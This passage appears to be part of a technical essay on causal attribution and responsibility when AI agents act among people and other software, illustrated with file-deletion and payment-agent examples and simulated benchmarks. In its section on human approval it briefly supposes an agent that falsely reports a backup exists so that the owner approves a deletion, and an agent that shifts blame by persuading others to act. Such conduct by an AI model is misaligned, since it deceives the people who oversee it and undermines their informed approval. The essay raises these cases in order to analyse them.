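Both models match the log, which contains a report at 17:00 and a deletion at 17:20. The first model would be more likely if the owner had left the file alone for months, opened the report at 17:18 and deleted only the files it listed. A calendar entry from the week before, or the deletion of many files that the agent never mentioned, would support the second. The first model is ruled out if the owner deleted the file before the report reached any of their devices.

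The owner's habits can also help show whether a report caused a deletion. Suppose the owner deletes nine in ten files that the agent reports as obsolete, and one in ten similar files that it doesn't report. If a report never makes the owner keep a file they would otherwise delete, about 89% of the deletions of reported files depended on the report, since (0.9 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.89. This estimate requires the two groups of files to be similar. An agent that reports only files that look abandoned will seem more influential than it is, because the owner is more likely to delete those files anyway.

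### Holding others fixed or letting them respond

Setting M to 0 in the first model lets the owner decide again. If D were held at 1 instead, the file would be gone with or without the report, and the agent would seem to have made no difference. This is a poor way to judge an actor that works through others, because it removes the only route by which the report could have had an effect.

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this error because an event needs only one witness to be a cause, and here the witness holds nothing fixed. But the definition also lets an investigator hold other actors' decisions fixed, which can add causes that would not count as causes if everyone could respond.

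*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies effects that pass through other actors' decisions. Its models have several actors who choose actions over a series of steps, and each sees only part of a situation that also changes by chance. In one example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine, and an assassin watches and poisons the other drink.

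The folder can have the same structure. Suppose it contains files 1 and 2, the owner can place a hold on only one, and the agent deletes whichever file has no hold. Let H be the file with the hold and A the file the agent tries to delete, so A = 3 − H. A file is lost if A and H differ.

| | H | A | Is a file lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| H set to 2, agent responds | 2 | 1 | Yes |
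| H set to 2, A held at 2 | 2 | 2 | No |

Because of the last row, the owner's choice of where to place the hold is a cause of the loss under the modified definition. Triantafyllou and colleagues find the corresponding conclusion about the bodyguard counterintuitive, since the bodyguard had no control over the result. Ranking worlds by normality doesn't help, because if poison and antidote in the same drink is the less normal combination, the death has no cause under any version of the Halpern–Pearl definition.

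The but-for test has a different flaw when applied to sets of actions. Suppose the agent deletes a file at 01:00, and its routine is to check again at 01:30 and delete the file if it is still there. The file would survive only if the agent acted differently at both times. The test therefore counts the agent's inactivity at 01:30 as part of the cause, along with the deletion at 01:00.

Their own definition uses each actor's information state, meaning whatever the actor's choice depends on. A but-for cause is a minimal set of actions whose change would have changed the outcome. An action in that set is part of the actual cause if the actor's information state would have been the same in the altered course of events. Otherwise, it is only a contingency. In the altered course of events, the agent would have seen a file at 01:30 where it actually saw none, so only the deletion at 01:00 is the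 cause. In the example with two files, the agent could have prevented the loss by deleting nothing, so its deletion is a but-for cause by itself and the owner's hold is not part of the cause.

For a language-model agent, the information state is roughly the model's input when it acts, which a transcript can preserve. Nobody has such a record for the owner. The definition also doesn't solve the copying problem, because it still doesn't count an agent that copies the owner's mark as a cause of the deletion.

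To see how often the definitions disagree, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for prizes. They examined games that a team of two agents had failed to win. When the team took 12 actions, the modified definition wrongly counted at least two of them as part of a cause in half of the games, and the but-for test wrongly counted at least three. Correcting these errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on how responsibility was calculated. Because Triantafyllou and colleagues judged errors by requirements they had proposed themselves, the experiment is good evidence that the choice of definition matters in games of this kind but weaker evidence that their definition is the right one.

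### Measuring the effect that passes through others

A yes-or-no verdict on causation doesn't show how much of an action's effect depended on other people's responses. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) considers an AI system that suggests treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician who can override it. If the patient did badly after the system suggested one treatment, another might seem better only because the clinician would have responded to it differently.

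Their measure compares three courses of events:

- The system suggests E, and everyone responds.
- Everything happens as it actually did.
- The system acts as it actually did, but the clinician acts as in the first course.

The difference in outcome between the last two is the effect that passes through the clinician. A simpler measure keeps the system's later suggestions fixed while the clinician responds. This measure is always zero for a clinician who ignores the suggestions and looks only at the patient, even though E could have changed the patient's condition and, through it, the clinician's next decisions.

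*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the total effect of an action into a part that passes through actors' later decisions and a part that passes through the state of the environment. In a simulated case, a clinician followed an AI system's advice at step 10 and the treatment failed. Overriding the advice would have given an 82% chance of success. Of this 0.82 effect, 0.374 (45.6%) passed through the later decisions of the clinician and the system, and 0.446 (54.4%) passed through the patient's condition.

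The division isn't as simple as adding two separate effects. Suppose the agent renames a file "old". The owner sees the name and deletes the file at 01:30, and the job would have deleted any file with that name at 02:00. Treat the job as part of the environment. Let Y(a, b) be 1 if the file is gone when the agent takes action a and the owner decides as if the agent had taken action b. With r for renaming and n for not renaming:

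Y(r, r) = 1, Y(r, n) = 1, Y(n, r) = 1, Y(n, n) = 0

Not renaming the file would have saved it, so the total effect is Y(n, n) − Y(r, r) = −1. But changing only the owner's response makes no difference, because the job still deletes the file. Changing only the name makes no difference either, because the owner still deletes it. The two effects are both 0 and don't add up to −1. Triantafyllou and colleagues' formula instead changes the owner's response first and the state second:

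Y(n, n) − Y(r, r) = [Y(r, n) − Y(r, r)] − [Y(r, n) − Y(n, n)] = 0 − 1

This attributes the entire effect to the file's name and none to the owner. If we changed the name first, the same arithmetic would attribute all of it to the owner. The sepsis percentages therefore also depend on the order of the changes, and they depend on an assumption about chance, like the earlier estimates for the agent told to tidy the folder.

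### Whether causation carries along a chain

On Lewis's theory, causation is transitive, so if the report caused the owner's decision and the decision caused the absence, the report caused the absence. *Causality and the Transitivity of Counterfactuals* quotes him as holding that "causation must always be transitive; causal dependence may not be".

In some chains, the first event is a but-for cause of the last. Suppose the agent lifts a hold on a file at 01:00, a job deletes the file at 02:00, and a sync removes the other office's copy at 03:00 because the original is gone. Each event is a but-for cause of the next, and lifting the hold is also a but-for cause of the copy's removal, since the copy would still exist if the hold had stayed in place.

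Now suppose the job deletes only marked files that have no hold. The agent marks the file, the owner receives a notice and places a hold, and the file is there at 09:00. Let X = 1 if the agent marks the file and H = 1 if the owner places a hold:

H = X

G = X ∧ (1 − H)

The mark caused the hold, because the owner wouldn't have placed one otherwise. The hold caused the file's survival, because the job would have deleted the marked file without the hold. But the mark didn't cause the survival, so an agent that placed the mark could not claim credit for saving the file. Without the mark, the job would have ignored the file, and no contingency would make the file disappear.

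*Sufficient Conditions for Causality to Be Transitive* (2022) gives conditions under which causation carries over along a chain of events in structural models. One that is easy to verify is that the first event can affect the last only through the middle one, and the middle one has just two values. Undoing the first event then changes the middle one to its other value, which changes the last. The mark fails this condition because it affects the file by two routes, exposing it to the job and prompting the hold. Causation can also fail to carry over when the middle event has more than two values. For example, a link in the agent's report may cause the owner to delete the file through a web page, and that deletion causes the file's absence. But the link isn't a cause of the absence if the owner would otherwise have typed a delete command.

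Chains among language-model agents can be much longer. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026) describes how a local error, such as an invented fact or a misdirected message, can spread through successive rounds of interaction, obscuring the root cause. An investigator who works backwards one link at a time may find an early error that led to every later step, even though the failure would have happened without it. To establish that the error was a but-for cause, the investigator must test its effect on the final outcome directly.

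### Free choices and human approval

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in the law, courts first ask whether conduct contributed to the harm and then apply limits to causal responsibility. One limit is the intervening act, or *novus actus interveniens*. Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law* explains that, in Hart and Honoré's account, another person's act breaks the causal chain only if it is "free, voluntary and informed".

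In the English case of Kennedy, a man injected himself with heroin that the defendant had prepared. PastPaperHero's study notes report that the House of Lords held that the man's autonomous choice broke the causal link. The link was not broken in Pagett, where the defendant used a girl as a human shield and a police officer shot her dead. The officer was acting to enforce the law, so the shot wasn't a free choice in Hart and Honoré's sense.

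On this view, if an owner knows what the file contains and freely deletes it after the agent's report, the owner is the only cause of its absence. If the agent falsely reported that a backup existed, the owner's choice wasn't informed, and the report is also a cause.

In a causal model, the report is a but-for cause in both cases, provided the owner would otherwise have kept the file. A defender of Hart and Honoré might object that D = M treats the owner as a machine. But the equation describes only what the owner would do, and one can write it so as to leave the choice open:

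D ∈ {0, 1} if M = 1; D = 0 if M = 0

The owner can refuse, but the deletion still depends on the report, so an actor's freedom to decide otherwise does not rule out dependence. The intervening-act principle is more persuasive as a limit on responsibility, or as a description of how people select causes, than as a test of dependence. Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that experimental psychology supports Hart and Honoré's principles of abnormality and choice, which is evidence that the intervening-act principle describes how people select causes.

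The disagreement has practical consequences when an agent must ask permission. Let Q = 1 if the agent requests a deletion and Y = 1 if the owner approves, after which the agent runs the command:

G = Q ∧ Y

When an agent asks an owner to approve a deletion and carries it out once approved, the request and the approval are both but-for causes of the deletion. The owner is therefore a cause as well as the agent. The approval also affects whether the agent acted within its permissions, and so how readily people will name the agent as the cause. On the intervening-act view, a free and informed approval makes the deletion the owner's act, if we regard the agent as merely carrying out the owner's decision. That condition is disputable because the agent acts last.

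Some systems instead go ahead unless the owner objects in time. If Y = 1 now means that the owner didn't object, the equation stays the same, so silence has the same role in a causal model as approval. The legal principle may treat them differently. *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (2025) discusses the view that an omission can be a cause but not an intervening cause. On that view, the owner's silence could also be a cause, but it wouldn't relieve the agent of causal responsibility.

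| What the owner does | Intervening-act view | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Approves with full knowledge | Owner is the cause | Both are causes |
| Approves after a false report of a backup | Agent remains a cause | Both are causes |
| Doesn't object before the deadline | Agent remains a cause | Both are causes |

A reader can't tell the first row from the second if the record shows only a click on "approve". The record needs to include what the agent told the owner. The causal model also makes it harder for an agent to shift blame by persuading someone else to act.

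### What an actor could have ensured or prevented

Strategic accounts concern what an actor had the power to bring about. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, connect this power to causation by turning a causal model into a tree of possible moves. They show that actors' choices are a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when those actors had a strategy that would have prevented it, provided everyone else acts according to the causal model.

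One example is a car with an obstacle detector, an automatic driving assistant and a distracted driver. The detector signals an obstacle, the assistant brakes, and the car avoids a collision. The signal is a but-for cause of this outcome, because without it neither the assistant nor the driver would have braked. The detector could therefore have let a collision happen by not signalling, but only because the driver was distracted.

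The condition about other actors plays the same role as D = M in the folder example. If the owner deletes only reported files, the agent could have prevented the deletion by staying silent, but it had no strategy that would have kept the file whatever the owner did. Kerkhove and colleagues' result is less useful for causes that require a witness, because an investigator must already know which variables to hold fixed.

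*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) drops the assumption that the other actors behave as they did. It adapts the NESS test to strategies, so an actor is responsible if some group's strategies guarantee the outcome with the actor's strategy added but not without it. It measures the degree of responsibility with the Shapley value, where v(S) is the probability of the outcome if the actors in S keep their strategies and everyone else tries to prevent it.

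In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If car 1 had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and car 2 with probability 0.6. When car 1 keeps its strategy and car 2 brakes, the chance of a crash is 0.6, so v({1}) = 0.6. Similarly, v({2}) = 0.2. If both brake, the chance is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Car 1's degree of responsibility is:

½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

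Car 2's degree is 0.24. Car 1's is higher because it had a better chance of stopping. The degrees add up to 0.88 because a 12% chance of a crash was unavoidable.

This method gives a different answer from the causal definitions on the late-preemption night, when the agent deletes the file at 01:00 and the job finds nothing at 02:00. The job's strategy of deleting the file if it is there guarantees the file's absence whatever the agent does, so v({job}) = 1. The agent's strategy also guarantees it, so v({agent}) = 1. With both, v = 1, and if both tried to keep the file, v would be 0. Each actor's degree of responsibility is therefore ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1/2, even though only the agent deleted the file.

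| What happened | Actor | Cause under modified Halpern–Pearl | Mu and Najib's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the file, job arrives later | Agent | Yes | 1/2 |
| Agent deletes the file, job arrives later | Job | No | 1/2 |
| Owner protects one of two files, agent deletes the other | Agent | Yes | 1 |
| Owner protects one of two files, agent deletes the other | Owner | Yes | 0 |
| Owner deletes the file only because of the agent's report | Agent | Yes | 1/2 |
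| Owner deletes the file only because of the agent's report | Owner | Yes | 1/2 |

With two files, the strategic answer is more plausible because the owner couldn't have prevented a loss by moving the hold. On the late-preemption night, the causal answer better explains how the file disappeared. The strategic figure is more useful for deciding what to change, since the job would have deleted the file even if the owner had taken away the agent's permission.

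## Which actors and events the causal model includes

Whether the agent's report caused the owner's deletion depended on how the investigator wrote one equation. Before writing any equations, an investigator chooses which actors and events to represent as variables, and this choice limits the possible verdicts.

The Halpern–Pearl and sufficiency-based definitions are relative to a causal model, so only the values of the model's variables can be causes. If no variable describes the cleanup job's run, no search through the model can identify that run as a cause. Similarly, under the definitions that work on a log, only logged actions can be causes.

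Halpern and Hitchcock argue that people choose a causal model's variables, but the world then determines which equations hold among them. In their example, a traffic engineer blames a serious accident on the road's design, an educator on poor driving lessons, a sociologist on a nearby pub and a psychologist on the driver's recent breakup. Halpern and Hitchcock consider all four answers reasonable. Many philosophers would object that causes don't depend on anyone's model, a view that Halpern and Hitchcock describe as prevailing in philosophy and compare to that of a chemist analysing the structure of a molecule. But even if there is one complete, objective list of causes, an investigator whose model omits an actor, such as the job, won't identify that actor as a cause.

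A model can leave out an actor and pass the usual checks. Suppose the cleanup job is off, the owner sends the agent a message asking it to keep the file, and the mail service loses the message. The agent deletes the file at 01:00 while tidying. Let A = 1 if the agent deletes the file and G = 1 if the file is gone at 09:00, so that G = A. This model yields the actual values, and its counterfactual is true, because the file would be there if the agent had left it alone. It therefore meets both of Hitchcock's conditions for an adequate model, although the mail service is missing. Now let D = 1 if the message arrives:

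A = 1 − D

G = A

Since D = 0 that night, the lost message and the agent's deletion are both but-for causes. Including the mail service in the model adds a cause, but the agent's deletion is still a cause. Omitting a backup cause, such as a job due at 02:00, is easier to detect, because the model then implies a counterfactual that the job's schedule would show to be false.

### Whose call removed the file

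A model with only the equation G = A ∨ J, where J = 1 if the job runs, doesn't distinguish the agent from the job on the late-preemption night. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude from such cases that, to show that one event was the cause and another was preempted, a model needs a variable whose value depends on which of them was the cause. In a murder trial, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered the body.

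For the folder, the obvious evidence is a log entry showing whose call removed the file. An investigator might represent it as one variable with the values "agent", "job" and "nobody", and let G = 1 unless the value is "nobody". If A is set to 0, the file is still absent, whether the variable is allowed to change to "job" or is held at "agent". The agent's deletion is therefore not a cause by itself under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

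The model must include the earlier pair of variables, R for the agent's removal of the file and L for the job's, so that an investigator can suppose that neither call removed it. The table gives the verdicts under the modified definition.

| Variables added to A, J and G | Agent's deletion | Job's run |
|---|---|---|
| None | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| Whether the file was absent at 01:30 | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
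| Who removed the file (agent, job or nobody) | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| Whether the agent's call removed it, and whether the job's call did | Cause | No |

A snapshot at 01:30 proves that the file disappeared before the job ran, but adding it to the model as a variable doesn't help by itself. Under the new equation, the file is gone at 09:00 if it was absent at 01:30 or the job ran, so the job's run is still sufficient whether or not the job found anything to delete. The log entry "agent" is good evidence that R = 1 and L = 0, and the investigator only has to enter these in the model as two separate facts.

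### Choosing variables

Halpern and Hitchcock say that no set of variables is uniquely correct. They judge a choice of variables by whether the resulting equations mislead people about what interventions would do.

A variable needs enough values to account for every outcome in the model. In one of their examples, a stuck door opens only if the homeowner pushes hard. The values "hard push" and "no hard push" are enough to explain whether the door opens. If the model also includes an alarm that any push sets off, the variable needs a third value for a normal push. Similarly, "deletes" and "does not delete" are enough to explain the file's absence, but not a notice that the owner receives whenever the agent opens the file.

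Two variables should not describe logically related events. "The agent ran a command" and "the agent ran a delete command" can't both be variables, because nobody could intervene to make the first false and the second true.

The choice of a variable's values can also exclude an event as a cause. Nobody could have deleted the file if the owner had never created it, so the but-for test seems to make its creation a cause of its deletion. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss the similar worry that birth is a cause of death. If a variable records whether Jones died just before his 80th birthday or went on living, neither value applies if he was never born, so the model can't count his birth as a cause of his death. An investigator can exclude the file's creation in the same way, by using a variable for whether the file that existed at 22:00 survived until 09:00.

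They suggest deciding whether a model has enough variables by checking whether the verdict stops changing as more are added. A lawyer could fairly object to a model whose verdict changes when one more variable is added. In their view, a variable placed on an existing path usually makes no difference, but one that creates a new path can. On the late-preemption night, adding a variable for the shell process between the agent's command and the file's removal would not change the verdict. L changes it because L creates a path from the agent's removal of the file, through the job's failure to delete it, to the file's absence. They offer this as an intuition and leave a full mathematical account to future research.

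### When added variables change the verdict

As variables are added to a causal model, the verdict on whether an event is a cause may never settle. Anyone can make an event a cause by adding a variable that gives it a new way of affecting the outcome, but this changes what the old model implied. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, therefore considers only conservative extensions, in which the old variables respond to every intervention on one another exactly as before.

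Suppose the agent renames a photo (A = 1) and an unrelated file is on the disk at 09:00 (F = 1). Suppose the model is then extended with a variable X, which is 1 if the disk is sound and 0 if it has a spreading fault, and that renaming anything forces the disk to repair itself. The file is then lost only if A = 0 and X = 0. The extension is conservative if the disk is sound in every context the old model covers. But under the updated definition, an investigator can suppose a fault, in which case the file's survival depends on the renaming, so the renaming now counts as a cause of the file's presence.

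Adding a variable Y that normally equals X can reverse this. Suppose that the file is also lost if the agent renames the photo while X and Y differ, and that without the renaming it is lost only when both are 0. The updated definition requires the outcome to hold when the investigator supposes a fault but leaves Y at its actual value of 1. The file is lost in that case because X and Y differ, so the renaming is no longer a cause. Halpern proves that variables can be added in this way forever, with the answer alternating between yes and no.

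Halpern finds this "somewhat disconcerting" but thinks normality deals with it in practice. Suppose it counts as less normal than what happened whenever the added variables take values other than those their equations give in the actual context. Then an event that was not a cause by itself can't become one. For example, a disk fault is less normal than a sound disk, so the renaming never becomes a cause. Causes made up of several events can still change, though not endlessly.

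Halpern admits that this is a strong assumption. It fits added variables that behaved as usual that night, but not a mail service that lost a message. Delivery would have been more normal than losing the message, so the guarantee doesn't apply when an investigator adds the mail service. Investigators are often looking for rare faults of this kind, so stability results give little reassurance about leaving them out.

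The philosopher Ned Hall objected that a bad choice of variables can produce an absurd cause. Suppose the agent deletes file 1 and the owner independently deletes file 2. A model could replace the agent's variable with one that is 1 if both delete their files or neither does, and 0 otherwise. File 1 is then gone exactly when this new variable and the owner's variable are equal. Both are 1, so if the owner's variable is set to 0 while the new variable stays at 1, file 1 survives, and the owner's deletion of file 2 becomes a but-for cause of the loss of file 1. Hall called a result of this kind "plainly silly", and no less silly for being relative to a model.

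Halpern replies that the same equations would be right for a different arrangement. If someone tells the agent only "do what the owner does", the owner's deletion of file 2 is a cause of the loss of file 1. The arrangement is a fact about the folder, and one could test it by stopping the owner and seeing what the agent does. So if someone checks the equations, the modeller can't reach whatever verdict they like by defining variables cleverly. But the check doesn't catch omissions, because the model without the mail service contains no false equation. Halpern concedes that the choice of variables can be abused.

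### Payment agents and lost messages

In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) measured the harm from leaving out a whole class of events. In each simulated episode, a payment agent handles one order. The customer's payment settles or fails at some point, and the agent must decide what to do before a shipping deadline. Four systems (a payment processor, a ledger, the company's planning software and a bank feed) receive messages about the payment. The simulator can delay, duplicate, lose or reorder these messages, post only half of a ledger entry, or show the agent old data. In a typical failure, the payment settles but the message to the processor gets lost. The agent keeps reading "pending" and closes the case, so the customer has paid but receives nothing.

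Several methods explain an agent's failure by changing one of its steps and rerunning the rest. Sharma checked three of them, including Causal Agent Replay, and found that none lets an investigator change an infrastructure fault.

Including infrastructure faults requires deciding what counts as one fault. Sharma first counted each type of fault, such as delay or duplication, as one fault. But combining the separately generated types failed to reproduce the actual deliveries in 199 of 240 episodes, because the types interact. For example, some reorderings become possible only after delays have bunched the messages together. Sharma then compared the actual deliveries with those of a fault-free run and counted each difference as one fault, which gave an average of 7.6 faults per episode. A fault such as "the settlement message never reached the processor" is an event that one can undo in the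 simulator.

#### Splitting the loss

The loss is how far the merchant ends up behind a reference that is told when the payment resolves. Let π be the agent's policy, w the actual course of events and w₀ the same order with every message repaired. Let π* be the best policy that uses no privileged information. Then:

Loss(π, w) = [Loss(π, w) − Loss(π, w₀)] + [Loss(π, w₀) − Loss(π*, w₀)] + Loss(π*, w₀)

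The bracketed terms are the effect of the infrastructure and the gap between the agent's policy and the best one. The last term is the loss that remains even with the best policy and perfect messages. The terms add up exactly because the intermediate quantities cancel. Sharma ran four policies on the whole set of orders:

| Policy | Mean loss | Infrastructure | Policy gap | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
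| Ships at the first sign of payment | $166.60 | −6.8% | 88.0% | 18.8% |
| Fixed rules | $213.63 | 75.1% | 10.2% | 14.7% |
| Loop of reading and acting | $134.15 | 59.3% | 17.3% | 23.4% |
| Gated on the payment being final | $31.37 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The negative figure means that faults helped the hasty policy on balance, because they sometimes removed the message that would have led it to ship too early.

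Sharma's formula calculates the effect of repairing the messages first and then the effect of replacing the policy, but the reverse order gives an equally exact split. In a worked episode, the settlement message was lost, another message arrived out of order at the bank feed, and the merchant lost $28.00. With all messages repaired, the same policy would have lost nothing, so the formula assigns all $28.00 to infrastructure. But if the best policy would have lost nothing even with the faulty messages, the reverse order assigns all $28.00 to the agent's policy. The earlier division of effects between the owner and the job also depended on the order of changes.

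#### The 545 planted episodes

To test methods for finding causes, Sharma took orders that a policy handled without loss, injected known faults and checked that a loss appeared. Another group had no harmful faults, but the policy lost money anyway. The 545 episodes fall into four strata:

| Stratum | Episodes | What produces the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 169 | One fault |
| Conjunctive | 126 | Two faults, harmful only together |
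| Overdetermined | 70 | Two faults, either one sufficient |
| Agent | 180 | The agent's own choices |

Each episode also contained harmless faults as distractors. In an earlier version without them, naming the earliest message identified the cause every time. The next table gives the percentage of episodes in which each method's first choice was a planted cause, and the average number of replays it needed in a separate test of repairs.

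| Method | Single | Conjunctive | Overdetermined | Agent | Replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the earliest late or missing message | 7 | 13 | 53 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Change only the agent's steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70.5 |
| Repair one message at a time | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 8.4 |
| Find the smallest set of messages whose repair removes the loss | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.3 |
| Divide the infrastructure effect by Shapley value | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 280.1 |

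The method that changed only the agent's steps misclassified all 365 infrastructure episodes and attributed $114,383.40 of loss to the agent, about $313 per episode. Sharma points out that this failure was predictable without an experiment, since a model without variables for messages can't identify a message as the cause. The experiment measured only how much loss the omission shifted to the agent, which depends on how often the simulator produces faults and how much they cost.

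"Misfiled" also needs a qualification, because an agent's step can be a but-for cause of a loss that Sharma's convention attributes to the planted faults. In the $28.00 episode, the agent-only method's answer was that the agent should have shipped the goods at the start, and shipping would have avoided the loss. Under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, the lost message and the failure to ship would both be causes. The agent-only method errs by assigning the full amount to the failure to ship and leaving out the lost message. Sharma adds that acting on the method's answers recovered 0.0% of the loss, but this is because the test counted only repairs to messages, though an operator can also change an agent's instructions.

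Repairing one message at a time finds none of the overdetermined cases, because the other fault still produces the loss. Searching for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair removes the loss does find them, and no set in the repair test had more than two messages. The operator can use such a set to decide what to fix, but it may omit some causes. In the $28.00 episode, repairing either faulty message would have removed the loss, so the smallest set contains only one of them, though both are but-for causes. The Shapley value assigns $14.00 to each. The smallest set can also include something that did not cause the loss. On the late-preemption night, the file survives only if both the agent and the job are stopped, though the job deleted nothing.

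In episodes without planted causes, the effects of single repairs did not add up to the whole infrastructure effect in 27.8% of cases with an infrastructure loss. In 5.6%, no single repair changed the loss. These figures come from Sharma's simulator and are not estimates for real payment systems.

These results are all exact because the policies are deterministic procedures. Sharma had no access to a language model, and a language-model agent could behave differently on each run even with the same messages. The messages also affect only what the agent sees, whereas in the shared folder the job can delete a file directly. A model of the folder therefore needs variables for what other actors do as well as for what the agent learns. The agent's alternatives came from a list of seven, so a better action outside the list would have made the agent's step look more important.

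### Controlling the other actors in a test

An investigator usually has to reconstruct what the other actors did and what they would have done, but people who build tests for agents can decide both in advance. *ARE* (2025), a platform from Meta for building simulated environments, records everything that happens as an event with a time. It classifies each event by whether the agent, the user or the environment initiated it. A scheduled message from a friend, for example, is an environment event. Some tools are available only to the user or the environment, so the agent can't perform an action under another actor's label.

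These labels show who produced an event, but not whether the agent caused it. A friend's reply can be labelled an environment event even though the agent's message prompted it. A test builder also specifies which events must happen before another one can, and can add conditions, such as cancelling a ride only if someone has booked one. These rules give the equations for the other actors' behaviour, which someone investigating a real folder would have to estimate. With the same starting state and random seed, the environment runs the same way each time, although the agent may still act differently.

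*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,120 scenarios in a simulated smartphone. Time passes while the agent is thinking, and messages arrive or appointments change without any action by the agent. The scoring software compares the agent's state-changing actions with a list that human annotators prepared, and checks their order and timing, so changes by other actors don't count as the agent's work. The software agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs, compared with 72% for a language model acting as the only judge.

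This kind of scoring works because the annotators have already decided what the agent should do, but it doesn't divide responsibility for a failure. In one group of scenarios, the software makes some tool calls fail at random and adds irrelevant events such as spam. An agent that doesn't recover from a failed call fails the scenario, although it might have succeeded with working tools. This is reasonable for a test of robustness, but measuring how much the broken tool contributed would require comparing the run with one of the same scenario without the added faults.

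#### Checking the outside change before scoring the agent

The other actors in a test can also malfunction. *EnvOS* changes records while an agent is working. Before testing an agent, the software confirms that the change happens once, at the intended moment, and affects no other record, and that a scripted agent can still complete the task. After each run, it checks whether the run was valid before scoring the agent. For example, if a clinic appointment moved before the agent had seen the original location, a wrong booking wouldn't show that the agent relied on outdated information. The agent also couldn't be blamed for ignoring a notice that never reached it.

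The researchers used these checks to test how agents respond to a silent change. In every run in the table, either the clinic's location or the insurance policy's limit changed, and only the information at the final step differed. The figures are successful runs.

| Task | Model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current record shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking | Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
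| Insurance claim | Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | – | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance claim | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | – | 5 of 10 |

In the clinic test, showing the new location worked significantly better than giving a reminder, even after correction for all the tests in the study (p = 0.003). Sonnet's improvement was significant in its own planned test (p = 0.008) but not after that correction (p = 0.078), and Gemini's was not significant. Opus looked up the policy again in all ten insurance runs where nothing extra appeared. The insurance instructions, unlike the clinic instructions, mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have encouraged this.

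The clinic results show why the choice of variables matters for blame. When Opus booked at the outdated location, a model that includes only the agent would attribute the error to Opus not acting on the change. A model that also includes the confirmation page identifies the page's omission of the location as another contributor, since showing the location led to success in almost every case. But the researchers ran each task only once per condition, and the comparisons varied the display while keeping the change. The comparisons therefore measure the effect of the display, not how often the agent would have succeeded if the location had never moved.

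The researchers also tested whether their software could recognise corrupted records, such as one in which the outside change happened too early. In one trial, a language model designed the cases from the rules without seeing the software. The software accepted all ten sound records. It caught 24 of the 26 corrupted ones and gave no verdict on the other two.

In a harder trial, another language-model agent designed the cases and wrote the program that generated them. The software caught 25 of 39 corrupted records, while simple log checks caught four. It also counted 12 corrupted records as clean and rejected three of 16 sound records. The researchers dispute 19 of the expected answers in this trial but kept the original scoring. Neither trial gives a general error rate, because the cases came from a small number of recorded runs and a language model chose the corruptions.

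While developing the tests, the researchers found 11 defects in their own system, seven of them in code that had already scored a run and produced a verdict on a model. Anyone who blames an agent based on such a score should therefore also ask for the record of when the outside change happened and what the agent saw.

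## Re-running the episode to test a causal claim

Replay means re-running a recorded episode with one or more events changed, to see whether the outcome changes. People who build tests for agents can re-run a whole task, including the changes the agent didn't make, and an investigator can sometimes do the same with a real incident. The agent and the other programs take the place of the equations in a causal model, so nobody has to specify how the agent would have behaved in a situation it never encountered.

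Take a night when the cleanup job is off and there is no hold. At 22:00 the agent writes in a shared note that the file is obsolete. At 01:00 a second agent tidies the folder, and at 09:00 the file is gone. The second agent performed the deletion. To test whether the outcome depended on the note, an investigator can go through these steps:

1. State the outcome (the file is absent at 09:00), the action (writing the note) and the alternative (not writing it).
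2. Restore the state just before 22:00 in a copy of the folder, including files, holds, schedules and the clock. Give the agent the same instructions, tools and message history as before.
3. Keep the note as written, run on to 09:00, and check that the copy behaves as the real folder did.
4. Restore the state again and leave the note out, whatever the agent would have chosen.
5. Let every other actor respond if it can run again. Otherwise, repeat or simulate what it did.
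6. Compare how often the file is absent at 09:00 with the note and without it.

### People and outside services

Step 5 is the hardest in a shared environment. The cleanup job and the second agent can run again in the copy, but the owner can't, because by now the owner knows that the file is gone. Suppose the owner had deleted the file after reading the note. An investigator could treat the owner in three ways:

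| Treatment of the owner | File at 09:00 without the note | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the recorded deletion | Gone | Hides any effect of the note on the owner |
| Leave the owner out | There | Assumes the owner would never have deleted it unprompted |
| Simulate the owner's response | Depends on the simulation | Gives back whatever the simulation assumes |

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) measures how unrealistic a recorded response can become when an earlier choice changes. In its simulated chain of steps, a later step copies an earlier one 90% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. Mahale redrew the earlier choice but kept the later one as recorded. When the redrawn choice differed from the original, the later step would have produced the recorded response only about 10% of the time. With 99% copying, the figure fell to 1%. By the same reasoning,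 repeating the owner's recorded decisions is least realistic when the owner follows the agent's advice most closely.

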